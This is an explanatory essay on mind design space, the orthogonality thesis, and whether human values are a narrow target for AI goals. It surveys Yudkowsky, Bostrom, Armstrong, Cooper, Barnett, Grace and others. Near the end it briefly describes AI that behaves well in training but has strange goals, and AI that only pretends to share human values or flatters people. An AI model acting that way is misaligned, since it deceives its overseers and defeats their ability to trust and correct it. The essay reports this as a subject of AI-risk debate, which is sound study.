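# The argument from the vast space of possible minds, and how possible minds should be weighted

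## What the space of possible minds is

The space of possible minds, or mind design space, is the set of all minds that could exist, pictured as a space in which each point is one design. Human minds take up a very small part of it. The rest includes animal minds, the minds of any extraterrestrials, minds that evolution could have produced but did not, and every artificial intelligence (AI) that anyone might build. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) gives roughly this list. Philosophers and AI researchers use the picture to argue about what an artificial mind would be like, especially what it would want.

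### Minds as points

The phrase comes from "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman. Ball (2022) quotes it at length in *The Book of Minds* and presents it as a call to think more systematically about a vague idea. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, including internal processes such as recognising a face, and then work out which mechanisms explain those abilities. He wanted this to replace the search for a single line between things with minds and things without. The survey would start with thermostats and engine speed controllers, which hardly anyone would call minds, and go on through bacteria and amoebae to mice, chimpanzees, people and computers.

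Calling a mind a point means that a list of features identifies it, much as three numbers identify a colour on a screen. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, quotes Ivan Havel's description of a space in which every conceivable ability has its own axis. Each intelligence is a point in this space, and its coordinates record how much of each ability it has. Some axes would have only two values, for abilities that are either present or absent.

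Sloman himself thought the space of possible minds had many breaks in it. *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (Sloman, 1996) gives an example. A purely reactive agent responds as soon as something triggers it, while a deliberative agent can represent several possible actions, compare them and choose one before acting. Making the reactive agent faster moves it smoothly through the space, but no amount of extra speed makes it deliberative.

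Yampolskiy argues more abstractly that if software could simulate any mind, including a brain, then each mind is a program, which is a string of ones and zeros and therefore a whole number. If we copy a mind whose favourite number is N and change the copy's favourite number to N+1, the copy knows something different, so by Yampolskiy's standard it is a different mind. We could repeat this step forever, so there are infinitely many minds. The set of minds is still countable, which means that an endless list could include every one.

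### Yudkowsky's map

The version of the picture that most of the later debate uses comes from a blog post of June 2008, Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew a set of nested regions:

```
+----------------------------------------------------------+
| OPTIMIZATION PROCESSES                                   |
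| natural selection                                        |
|  +----------------------------------------------------+  |
|  | MINDS IN GENERAL                                   |  |
|  |  +----------------------------------------------+  |  |
|  |  | POSTHUMAN MINDS                              |  |  |
|  |  |  +----------------------------------------+  |  |  |
|  |  |  | TRANSHUMAN MINDS                       |  |  |  |
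|  |  |  |   . all human minds                    |  |  |  |
|  |  |  +----------------------------------------+  |  |  |
|  |  +----------------------------------------------+  |  |
|  +----------------------------------------------------+  |
+----------------------------------------------------------+
```

All humans fit in the dot. Transhuman minds may be far cleverer than any human, but humans would still recognise them as people. Posthuman minds are whatever transhuman minds could grow into. The next region is minds in general, which includes AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. The outermost region holds optimization processes, which steer towards a small set of outcomes out of a very large number of possibilities. Natural selection belongs there because it produces wings and eyes without being a mind.

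The dot is small because humans belong to one sexually reproducing species and share one brain architecture. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) makes the same point by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to other humans, who compare humans only with each other, but under a microscope their brains would show the same layers, types of neuron and neurotransmitters. "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot rather than a family of similar things, and Yudkowsky compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

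In the comments, one reader asked what counted as a mind, given that human brains did, evolution did not, and AIXI might or might not. (AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run.) Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but disliked one of the arguments for it. Yudkowsky had said that two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which share an ancient molecular machine. Goetz answered that every English document shares the word "the", which does not make *Hamlet* closer to an English restaurant menu than to a foreign play. The distance between two minds depends on which features we compare, and the map does not specify them.

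### Goals, and why they need a space of their own

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives the example of a person held at gunpoint, who may put great effort into whatever the gunman demands but whose final goal is to avoid being shot. He also suggests, as a rough test, that something has goals if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If an agent ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is probably among its goals.

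A utility function is a precise way of writing a goal down. It gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A bare ranking is not enough once chance comes in: someone who ranks tea above water and water above nothing has not yet said whether to risk the water for a chance of tea. With numbers the agent can work out an expected utility for each action,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

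where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome given action a, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose utility is the number of paperclips. One action yields 10 paperclips for certain, and another has an even chance of 30 or none. The second has an expected utility of 15, so the agent takes it. If U counted rescued sailors instead, the arithmetic would be the same. For an agent built like this, Armstrong observes, one could simply swap in a different utility function. Humans and neural networks have no such separate part to swap, and he treats them as the harder case.

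The space of minds is different from the space of goals, though the two are easy to confuse. A mind has a memory, a speed and a way of learning as well as its goals, so many minds can share one goal. Some minds may have no final goals, since Yampolskiy allows for such systems. Some designs also cannot hold certain goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of AIXI-tl, a cut-down version of AIXI, whose goals can concern only what comes in through its senses, such as a reward signal. Giving it a goal about diamonds in the outside world would take a serious redesign.

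The two spaces may even differ in size. A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft of Armstrong's paper, pointed out that if a goal is any ranking of possible states of the world, there are uncountably many goals, too many to fit on an infinite list. All programs can be put on such a list, so almost all goals in this sense belong to no program.

A goal's share of the possible goals can therefore differ from the share of possible minds that have it. If there were 100 possible minds and three possible goals, and 90 of the minds had the first goal, five had the second and five had the third, then the first goal would be one third of the possible goals but 90% of the minds would have it.

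### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." This means that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so you can infer very little about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. For example, a brilliant agent's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

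The qualifier "more or less" is needed because a very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay clever for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

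The Arbital entry on the orthogonality thesis distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that is feasible to pursue, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because wanting the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Both forms are about which designs are possible, not which ones anyone will build. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

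### Conceivable, physically possible and reachable minds

"Possible" can mean at least three things here, and people in the debate often switch between them without saying so. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that people make this kind of switch with the orthogonality thesis, defending it in a sense that is true but useless and then applying it in a sense that is useful but implausible.

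The widest set contains every conceivable mind, meaning any mind whose description contains no contradiction. It includes AIXI, even though AIXI is incomputable. It also includes Laplace's demon, an imagined being with enough computing power to work out the whole future from the laws of physics.

Physically possible minds are the conceivable ones that could exist in our universe, with its limited matter, energy and time. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, stresses that this limit excludes many minds, since some utility functions do not correspond to anything in real physics and an agent could not work towards them. Armstrong argues that many minds remain. In his thought experiment, an unlimited agent like AIXI has some goal and is given the task of designing an AI that could run in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, that AI is physically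 possible, even though the agent itself is not.

The narrowest set is the reachable minds, those that an actual development process has a non-negligible chance of producing. Whether a mind is reachable depends on the process and the starting point. Sloman's discussion of routes through design space provides an example. He suspects that nothing anyone could do to a frog's egg's surroundings would turn the egg into a giraffe, even though giraffes are physically possible. He also suggests that it may be impossible to assemble a working adult human brain directly, but leaves open that a laboratory could grow one.

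Today the process is mostly training, in which a computer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its performance. In *AI is found, not designed*, Elmore describes training as a local search that stops when any further step would make the results worse. The resulting mind is the best one the search found, but not necessarily the best one possible.

Even the set of "minds that we could build" is wider than the set of "reachable minds". Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI, they could give it any of an enormous range of goals, including any goal that a single human has ever had. In the same paper, he says that a specific team using specific methods will build the first such AIs, and will probably aim for a narrow part of the space of goals.

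### What "most" requires

Each region in Yudkowsky's drawing has an area, but he doesn't explain in the post what the areas represent. Claims about "most minds" or "a tiny fraction of minds" require a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to the parts of a space so that the sizes of separate parts add up to the size of the whole.

A bag with nine red marbles and one blue marble shows the idea. The obvious way to measure the bag is to count the marbles, which makes it 90% red. But if each red marble weighs 1 gram and the blue one weighs 91, the bag is 91% blue by weight. Both measures are good, and which one helps predict the next draw depends on how the marbles are drawn. A blindfolded person who is equally likely to pick any marble will usually pull out a red one, while a machine that picks marbles in proportion to their weight will usually pull out the blue one.

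If there are infinitely many red marbles and infinitely many blue ones, counting can't tell us what fraction are blue, even before anyone draws one. If they are laid out in a row so that every tenth marble is blue, a tenth of them seem to be blue. But because neither colour ever runs out, the same marbles, with none added or removed, can also be laid out so that red and blue alternate, and then half of them seem to be blue.

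Minds raise the same problem. Yampolskiy's trick with favourite numbers also works on a mind with thoroughly human values, so there are infinitely many possible minds with human values and infinitely many without. *Artificial Fun* (2016) accepts that the set of minds is infinite but concludes that the majority of possible minds are more intelligent than human ones, a claim that requires a measure on that set.

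One remedy is to give the marbles weights that shrink fast enough to add up to 1, such as a half for the first marble in the row, a quarter for the second and an eighth for the third. Every set of marbles then has a definite size. Under these weights, the blue marbles make up 1/1023 of the total in the first layout and a third in the second, so the answer depends on the order chosen. Equal weights would avoid the need to choose an order, but they cannot add up to 1 on an endless list.

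Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) takes the same approach for a different purpose. To work out how improbable an achievement is, he first puts a measure on the space of possible outcomes, and he writes that "if it's discrete, you can just count". Counting works as long as the space is finite.

### Two conclusions from vastness

People draw two conclusions from the size of mind design space. The first is that for almost any property a mind might have, some possible mind lacks it, so nobody should assume that all minds are curious, get bored, or come to value kindness as they grow cleverer. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion in his post and supports it with a count of the minds that a trillion bits could specify.

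The other conclusion is that an artificial mind probably won't have human values unless something causes it to, because most possible minds don't have them. Yampolskiy similarly hopes that the study of minds will highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of humanity. Arbital's short entry *Mind design space is wide* mentions both kinds of claim. It describes a statement about every possible AI as much more dubious than a statement about at least one, and adds that people may still ask what most mind designs are like.

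## The view that vastness only rules out claims about all minds

The main lesson Yudkowsky draws from his map is to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". On this modest reading, we cannot use the size of the space to predict what the next AI will want.

### Two to the trillionth power chances

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (125 gigabytes) or fewer. There are 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of a trillion bits, a number with about 300 billion digits. Yudkowsky therefore gives a universal claim, such as "all minds get bored", two to the trillionth power chances to be false, because one exception refutes it. An existence claim, such as "at least one mind never gets bored", has as many chances to be true, because one example proves it. "No mind would do that" is also a universal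 claim, because it means that all minds refrain.

Strictly, the figure counts descriptions. Most strings of a trillion bits would describe nothing that thinks, and two strings might describe the same mind. This hardly matters because even if only one string in a googol (a one followed by a hundred zeros) described a new mind, the number of minds would still have about 300 billion digits, only about 100 fewer than the original figure.

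Arbital gives the same argument with smaller numbers in two entries. The one on the orthogonality thesis uses a million bits, and the one on the width of mind design space uses a billion yes-or-no design choices. The second entry adds that if most designs seem to have some property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it. The modest reading therefore also counts against some pessimists, because "no advanced AI could be safe" is a universal claim about minds, with as many chances to be false as "every advanced AI will be kind".

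### Against anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky is arguing against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human. He thinks people arrive at claims about all minds by imagining what they would do in a mind's place. They may also imagine a mind doing something, think of their own reasons not to do it, and conclude that no such mind could exist. For example, someone who hears about an AI that only makes paperclips might object that it wouldn't have any fun. Arbital suggests asking in reply whether some possible minds don't pursue fun.

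Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found her attractive and never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the monster. An alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, temperature, injury and its offspring, and a social alien might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

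This argument is stronger than the count because it gives a reason to think motives can vary. If evolution explains why humans fear injury, then a mind with a different origin might not fear it. Bostrom also denies that so much variety makes AIs unpredictable. If we know an AI's designers were competent, we can predict its goals from theirs, and a detailed copy of a person's brain might inherit that person's motives.

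### Why the count proves nothing alone

There are infinitely many triangles, and none has four sides. Having four sides contradicts being a triangle, so looking at more triangles won't turn up a four-sided one.

The phrase "chances to be false" suggests that each mind is an independent chance for a claim to fail. If each of a trillion minds had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of lacking some property, we would expect about a thousand exceptions, and the probability of there being none would be practically zero. But the chances may not be independent. If the property follows from being a mind, then every mind has it, however many there are.

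Suppose, for example, that minds differ in only three ways: whether they are curious, whether they get bored and whether they like music. If all three features can vary freely, four of the eight possible minds lack curiosity, so "all minds are curious" is false. Now suppose that only curious minds can get bored. Two of the eight combinations become impossible, and "every mind that gets bored is curious" is true of the remaining six. Adding a million more features that vary freely would multiply the number of possible minds by 2^1,000,000, but the claim would still have no exceptions.

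A commenter on *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* objected that the count works if the property corresponds to a particular bit in the mind's specification, but is unconvincing for higher-level properties. The commenter's example was the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for all programs, so none of the minds in Yudkowsky's count can do it either. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had qualified his statements, and the post does limit its claim to "almost any kind of logically consistent property". The qualification saves the claim, but it means we have to know that a property is consistent before we can use the count, and in arguments about goals that is often the point in dispute.

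Arbital calls the argument "exceptionally generic" and considers whether it proves too much, since a disbeliever could also use the number of possible minds to argue for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds may exist, but they might be weak, limited in intelligence, complicated to specify or unlikely ever to occur. For someone who finds a desire for paperclips equally bizarre, the argument supports at best an "Ultraweak" version of the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's answer may well be right, but it relies on the difference between goals and beliefs and does not depend on the number of possible minds. An agent that knows as well as we do which actions lead to more paperclips is at no disadvantage in doing science, while an agent that gets its sums wrong has no obvious way to avoid a disadvantage.

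Some people think that intelligent minds cannot have certain goals. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues for this from moral realism, the view that some things are objectively worth pursuing. It claims that a mind millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly if it were fully rational. After weighing objections, the writer puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis at about 50%. If the argument from moral realism is right, a brilliant and fully rational paperclip maker is as impossible as a four-sided triangle. Critics therefore have to find a mistake in the reasoning, and can't answer it by citing the 2^trillion possible minds.

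The vast number of possible minds does shift the burden of proof. Anyone who says that all minds value kindness needs a reason that applies to every design, and being unable to imagine an exception isn't enough. But if they offer such a reason, we have to examine it. The number of possible minds doesn't refute it by itself, just as the fact that nearly all prime numbers are odd doesn't refute a proof that 2 is even.

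### Showing that a mind is possible without counting

The day after his post on mind design space, Yudkowsky applied the count of possible minds to arguments. He wrote in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that it "would seem to" follow that for any argument, some possible mind rejects it. He then gave a better reason. Suppose a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts when the mind has just accepted an argument. Engineers could build a nearly identical system with a hidden mechanism that changes the output to −3 volts at that moment. An argument that convinced every possible mind would somehow have to stop this mechanism from working.

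The rigged machine shows that some physical system would not accept the argument, but not that the system would reason well. A philosopher who thinks that morality binds all rational beings could call it irrational. In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no rigged reasoner, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A reasoner who uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 probability of being red. Another reasoner, who began with different beliefs about the barrel, can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and get 2/7. Yudkowsky allows that the second reasoner's starting beliefs may be less "reasonable", but they aren't contradictory.

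Armstrong defends the possibility of intelligent agents with strange goals without counting possible minds. Besides the thought experiment about an unlimited agent that designs a limited one, he lists what a person who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist in the real world. They must also believe that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years would fail to design one, that no pattern of rewards could train one, and that no environment could cause one to evolve. Finally, they must believe that even a whole society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so, which Armstrong thinks goes against everything we know about human nature.

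He also argues from the possibility of Oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose someone built an Oracle and let a less capable AI, about as clever as a person, consult it. Before acting, the less capable AI would ask what each of its options would lead to, then pick whichever did most for its own goal, G. The pair would work as one superintelligent system that pursued G. So anyone who thinks no such system is possible must also think nobody could build an Oracle, or must find some other flaw in the combination.

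The Oracle example is harder for the moral realist to answer than the count. The realist can respond to the count by saying that none of those trillions of minds combines great intelligence with a worthless goal, but the Oracle example requires the realist to say which part would fail. The realist might say that the Oracle would refuse to answer, or that the combined system would be powerful without being fully rational. The second answer may save the philosophical position, but the system would still turn things into paperclips.

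Armstrong says his arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents that people could build, but do not prove it. They are stronger against "convergence", the claim that every superintelligence of human design would end up with one of a small set of goals, than against "incompleteness", the claim that large categories of goals are out of reach. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

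### From possible to probable

A possible outcome can have almost any probability. A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, writes that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this has almost no bearing on the goals real cars will have.

Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that advocates of work on AI risk often overlook this difference. Like Geraschenko, Cooper suspects a switch between two claims, and calls it a "motte and bailey" after a type of medieval castle. People lived in the bailey, an open yard, and retreated to the motte, a fortified mound, when enemies came. In the same way, a debater can assert an ambitious claim and retreat to a safer one under criticism. The safe claim here is that almost any goal could go with high intelligence. One ambitious claim is that there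 is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, which Cooper finds plausible but in need of its own evidence. A still more ambitious one is that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, so that an AI will almost certainly be unfriendly. (That last step also needs the premise that a random goal would be worthless to us.)

Cooper blames the slide partly on wording. Many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a claim about frequencies. Armstrong's statement that high intelligence provides "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible goals sounds to Cooper like a claim that every goal is about equally likely. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that anyone who read it that way had misunderstood the word "constraint".

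There is some evidence, though not much, that people make this mistake. When Cooper asked online what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 respondents chose an answer saying that intelligence and goals had no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have influenced them. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of people in the effective altruism movement who knew the thesis took it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent. Two commenters said the post had corrected their impressions, one of whom had thought the thesis was the main reason researchers worried about AI.

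Treating a small share of mind design space as a low probability can also lead to complacency. In 2012 MinibearRex reopened discussion of Yudkowsky's post, and a reader called Shmi quoted the trillion-bit passage as a reason not to worry about simulated minds being tortured. Shmi argued that such minds are a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Another reader, wedrifid, replied that this fraction had almost nothing to do with how likely they were to exist, because someone might create them on purpose or by making a small mistake while trying to build a friendly AI.

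Byrnes mainly replied to Cooper that the safe claim had always been the "real" orthogonality thesis. That claim doesn't show that AI will be hard to align, and experts who think it will be rely on further arguments. Byrnes accepted roughly that intelligence and goals are unrelated across all possible intelligent algorithms, but thought it much less likely that programmers would build an AI with a goal picked uniformly at random. Cooper answered that the post was about non-experts, who make up most of the movement and decide where to give money and which careers to pursue.

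An exchange in the same comments supports Byrnes, at least about Yudkowsky. A reader quoted from a summary Yudkowsky wrote for the economist Bryan Caplan. The passage began with the orthogonality thesis and ended by calling unfriendly AI a critical problem. The reader objected that this showed only that AI would not *necessarily* be friendly. Another commenter pointed out that the next sentence in the summary began "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve", and the first reader admitted missing it.

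Even if the safe claim was the point all along, critics can still ask whether it was worth making. One commenter called it almost trivial and said nobody sane would deny it, but people have. Armstrong cites the computer scientist András Kornai, who takes seriously an argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial*, a reply to an AI researcher who had dismissed the thesis, gives the young Yudkowsky as another example. He argued for building a superintelligence quickly because he thought it would work out the meaning of life, then later changed his mind, partly through thinking about orthogonality. Commenters on that post accepted this history but said the thesis was useless for estimating risk, since it is compatible with any probability of bad goals from 0 to 1.

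More recent critics often concede that a possible mind could have any goal, and argue on other grounds. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, from April 2026, accepts that pure reason can't compel a mind that starts from no assumptions. It argues that among agents that arise, survive, improve themselves and compete, goals that favour greater intelligence and keeping more options open have an advantage over other goals. This could be true even if every conceivable goal belongs to some possible mind.

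## The view that human values are a small target

Many people who worry about AI go further than this. They think a very capable AI would probably have goals that are bad for us, because so few of the goals it could have are good. Their argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI will be able to reshape the world to suit its final goals.
2. Only a tiny share of possible goals are acceptable, meaning that a very capable AI could pursue them while leaving people alive and well off.
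3. No known way of building AI selects for acceptable goals precisely enough to overcome these odds.
4. Nothing else, such as intelligence itself, pushes AIs towards acceptable goals.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligent AI that people build by any known method will probably have an unacceptable goal. The orthogonality thesis supports premise 4 but doesn't establish it, because intelligence could make kindness likely without making it certain.

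Premises 2 and 3 depend on each other. Suppose one possible goal in 2^100 is acceptable, and the designers' methods apply 60 bits of selection pressure, where each bit halves the number of goals still in the running. Only about one goal in 10^18 survives. But even if every acceptable goal is among the survivors, only one survivor in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, is acceptable. Another 40 bits would leave only acceptable goals, and 39 would give a 50% chance of success if all the survivors were equally likely. A small target therefore makes failure likely only if the designers' methods fall well short of the selection pressure it requires.

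### Complexity and fragility

Two ideas about human values support premise 2. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines the first as the thesis that what people care about can't be summed up in a few simple rules. In technical terms, human values have a long description length, meaning that even the shortest program that specified them would be long. A longer entry with the same title discusses a list of basic human goods by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes happiness and freedom. Freedom has to stay on the list even though free people tend to be happier, because an agent that cared only about happiness could produce more of it by making a huge number of brains, each set to maximum happiness and none of them free.

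The second idea, fragility of value, is that losing even a small part of our values could lead to a terrible result. The LessWrong entry compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Complexity and fragility don't always go together. A photograph takes millions of bits to describe but is still recognizable with a few wrong pixels, while a four-digit PIN is simple but useless if one digit is wrong. If human values are like the photograph, an AI could get many details wrong and still be good for us.

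In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that human values are like a phone number, in that getting most of them right isn't enough. He thought the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. His main example is a mind with almost all our values except boredom, which finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience and so can't enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure that such a mind is possible. He thought that some single omissions would be ruinous, but not all.

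Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. An agent that wants the best dinners should try several restaurants, but once it is confident that it has found the best one, it should eat there every night. He thinks the vast majority of possible agents that maximise expected utility would behave like this, and that wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution.

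Yudkowsky also considers readers who would happily leave the future to alien minds with alien values. He says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is a human one, and a paperclip maximiser would do nothing to create such a universe.

### From random goals to trained ones

Arbital's *Random utility function* states this view as a claim about randomly drawn utility functions. It writes each utility function U as a program and draws it with probability roughly proportional to 2^(−K(U)), where K(U) is its description length in bits. A goal that takes ten more bits to describe is therefore about a thousand times less likely. Arbital suggests adjusting the draw so that it doesn't nearly always produce goals that are extremely simple or that nobody could pursue. It claims that if a superintelligence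 pursued a goal from this draw, the best outcome it could achieve by its own standards would almost certainly be worth almost nothing by ours.

This version of the thesis doesn't predict what goals real AIs will have. Arbital notes that the random draw doesn't represent the goals that agents in the universe actually have, and nobody plans to build an AI with a randomly drawn goal. To reach a conclusion about real AIs, we also need premise 3.

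Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend that premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that *IABIED Book Review* quotes, they write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. One reason is that engineers don't write an AI's goals. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that nobody can tell from a network's billions of weights how it will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI that behaves nicely in training will turn out to have strange goals when its circumstances change.

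Yudkowsky and Soares imagine intelligent birds who care about having a prime number of stones in their nests much as most people care about not murdering, to show how arbitrary our values might look from outside. They also think human kindness has an unusual history. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the book's online supplement, they suggest that kindness may have begun because our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as models. When we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we imagine it happening to us, and we wince. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn to predict people from scratch, and it could do so without wincing. They compare this to a robot arm, which works without blood.

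Human values also depend on accidents of culture. They think the belief that all souls are equal before God helped end slavery, and they aren't sure people would have ended it without that belief. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely than an alien society to develop such concern spontaneously.

They present the story about wincing as a guess. If it is right, it rules out one way for AI to become kind, but it doesn't show how many other ways there are. An AI that learns from human writing has a source of human attitudes that an alien would lack, though whether designers can use it is a separate dispute.

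### The lottery comparison

*IABIED Book Review* argues that someone can be confident an AI's preferences will be bad even if they are practically impossible to predict, just as a person can be sure of losing a lottery without knowing the winning number.

Yudkowsky had used the same comparison in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008). A reporter asked a man in Australia about his chances in a new lottery, and he replied, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The man wrongly applied the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another, to winning and losing instead of to the possible draws. If a lottery draws six balls from 45, there are 8,145,060 combinations, only one of which wins him the jackpot. Yudkowsky calls "you won't win" an antiprediction, a statement that sounds like a bold claim about the future but only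 requires us not to single out one small possibility. He thinks "aliens won't have a sense of humour" is another.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human. We can't predict Stockfish's moves, but we can predict that it will beat us. This comparison supports premise 1 because it is about whether an AI would get what it wants, whereas the lottery comparison is about what it would want.

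The lottery comparison works for goals only if three things are true. The first is that there is a right way to divide up the possibilities, as there is with lottery balls. The man went wrong by dividing the lottery's outcomes into winning and losing, but it isn't obvious which division is right for goals, or whether any is.

The draw must also be fair. We trust the figure of one in eight million because we know a machine mixes the balls and doesn't favour anyone's ticket. If the man's sister ran the machine and was trying to make him win, we would want to know how good she was at cheating, and the number of combinations would matter much less. The draw could also be unfair without anyone cheating. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that traits useful to many kinds of mind will be common, and humans probably have a good number of them, so humour in aliens wouldn't be so surprising.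 Another reader answered that evolution could probably solve the same problems in other ways, and that a solitary species would have little use for jokes.

Finally, the argument requires that few possible minds have acceptable values. In the lottery, the chance of matching all six numbers is about one in eight million, but the chance of matching at least three is about one in 42. If an AI with roughly the right values is good enough, the better comparison is matching some of the numbers.

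### What counts as a hit

People who call human values a small target could mean that few goals match human values exactly, that few lead to a future that is good by human standards, or that few would leave humans alive. The last condition is the easiest to meet, since an AI could leave humans alive and still give them a miserable future.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the phrase "human values" changes its meaning in the course of the argument. The argument requires that humans share these values, that it would be catastrophic for AIs to lack them, and that they are an extremely narrow target. Barnett considers three things the phrase could mean, and finds that each makes one of these claims false:

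- If human values are what individuals want for themselves, such as wealth and status for their own families, then humans don't share them. Almost everyone alive a century ago has died, so nearly all the values of that time have already gone.
- If they are the rules that let people live together, such as laws against murder and theft, then they aren't a narrow target. Many alien civilisations could come up with the same rules.
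- If they are the tastes and customs of particular cultures, then losing them wouldn't be catastrophic.

One reader replied that AIs might have a rule against murder that doesn't cover us, just as ours has never covered animals. Barnett answered that AIs will learn from human data and work within human institutions, which already treat humans as persons, so it would be natural for AIs to do the same. He claimed only that the target isn't extremely narrow, not that AIs are certain to treat humans as persons.

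Yudkowsky and Soares respond to part of this in *Human Values Are Contingent*, where they write that by "alignment is hard" they mean it is hard to stop a superintelligence from killing literally everyone. Most people would choose survival over extinction, so this value is widely shared, and losing it would be catastrophic. The remaining question in Barnett's dilemma is whether the target is narrow.

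But this answer makes the examples in *Value is Fragile* less relevant. The example of a mind that repeats one perfect day forever shows that a good future is a small target, but not that human survival is, since the perfect day could include people. For survival, Yudkowsky and Soares need another argument. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that flourishing people are not the most efficient way to achieve most goals, so a superintelligence will keep them around only if it specifically cares about them. This argument relies on a claim about how agents pursue their goals, and it would apply even if human values were simple.

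### Near misses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that human values are a region rather than a single point. People would probably still disagree after thinking for as long as they liked, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. If an AI's values fall within this region, the future it shapes is no worse in expectation than one shaped by some other human. Grace concludes that we need to know how large the errors in AI values will be and how large an error we can tolerate, not just that there will be errors.

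Grace also questions the examples of fragility. Removing boredom entirely is a large change, so the harm it would do doesn't tell us much about small errors. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI systems that learn to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI that learns from large amounts of data makes different mistakes.

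The first of two good replies to this is that knowing what people value is different from wanting it. A face generator only has to produce faces, while an AI that understood human values perfectly could use that knowledge to flatter us. Grace accepts that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share our values, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

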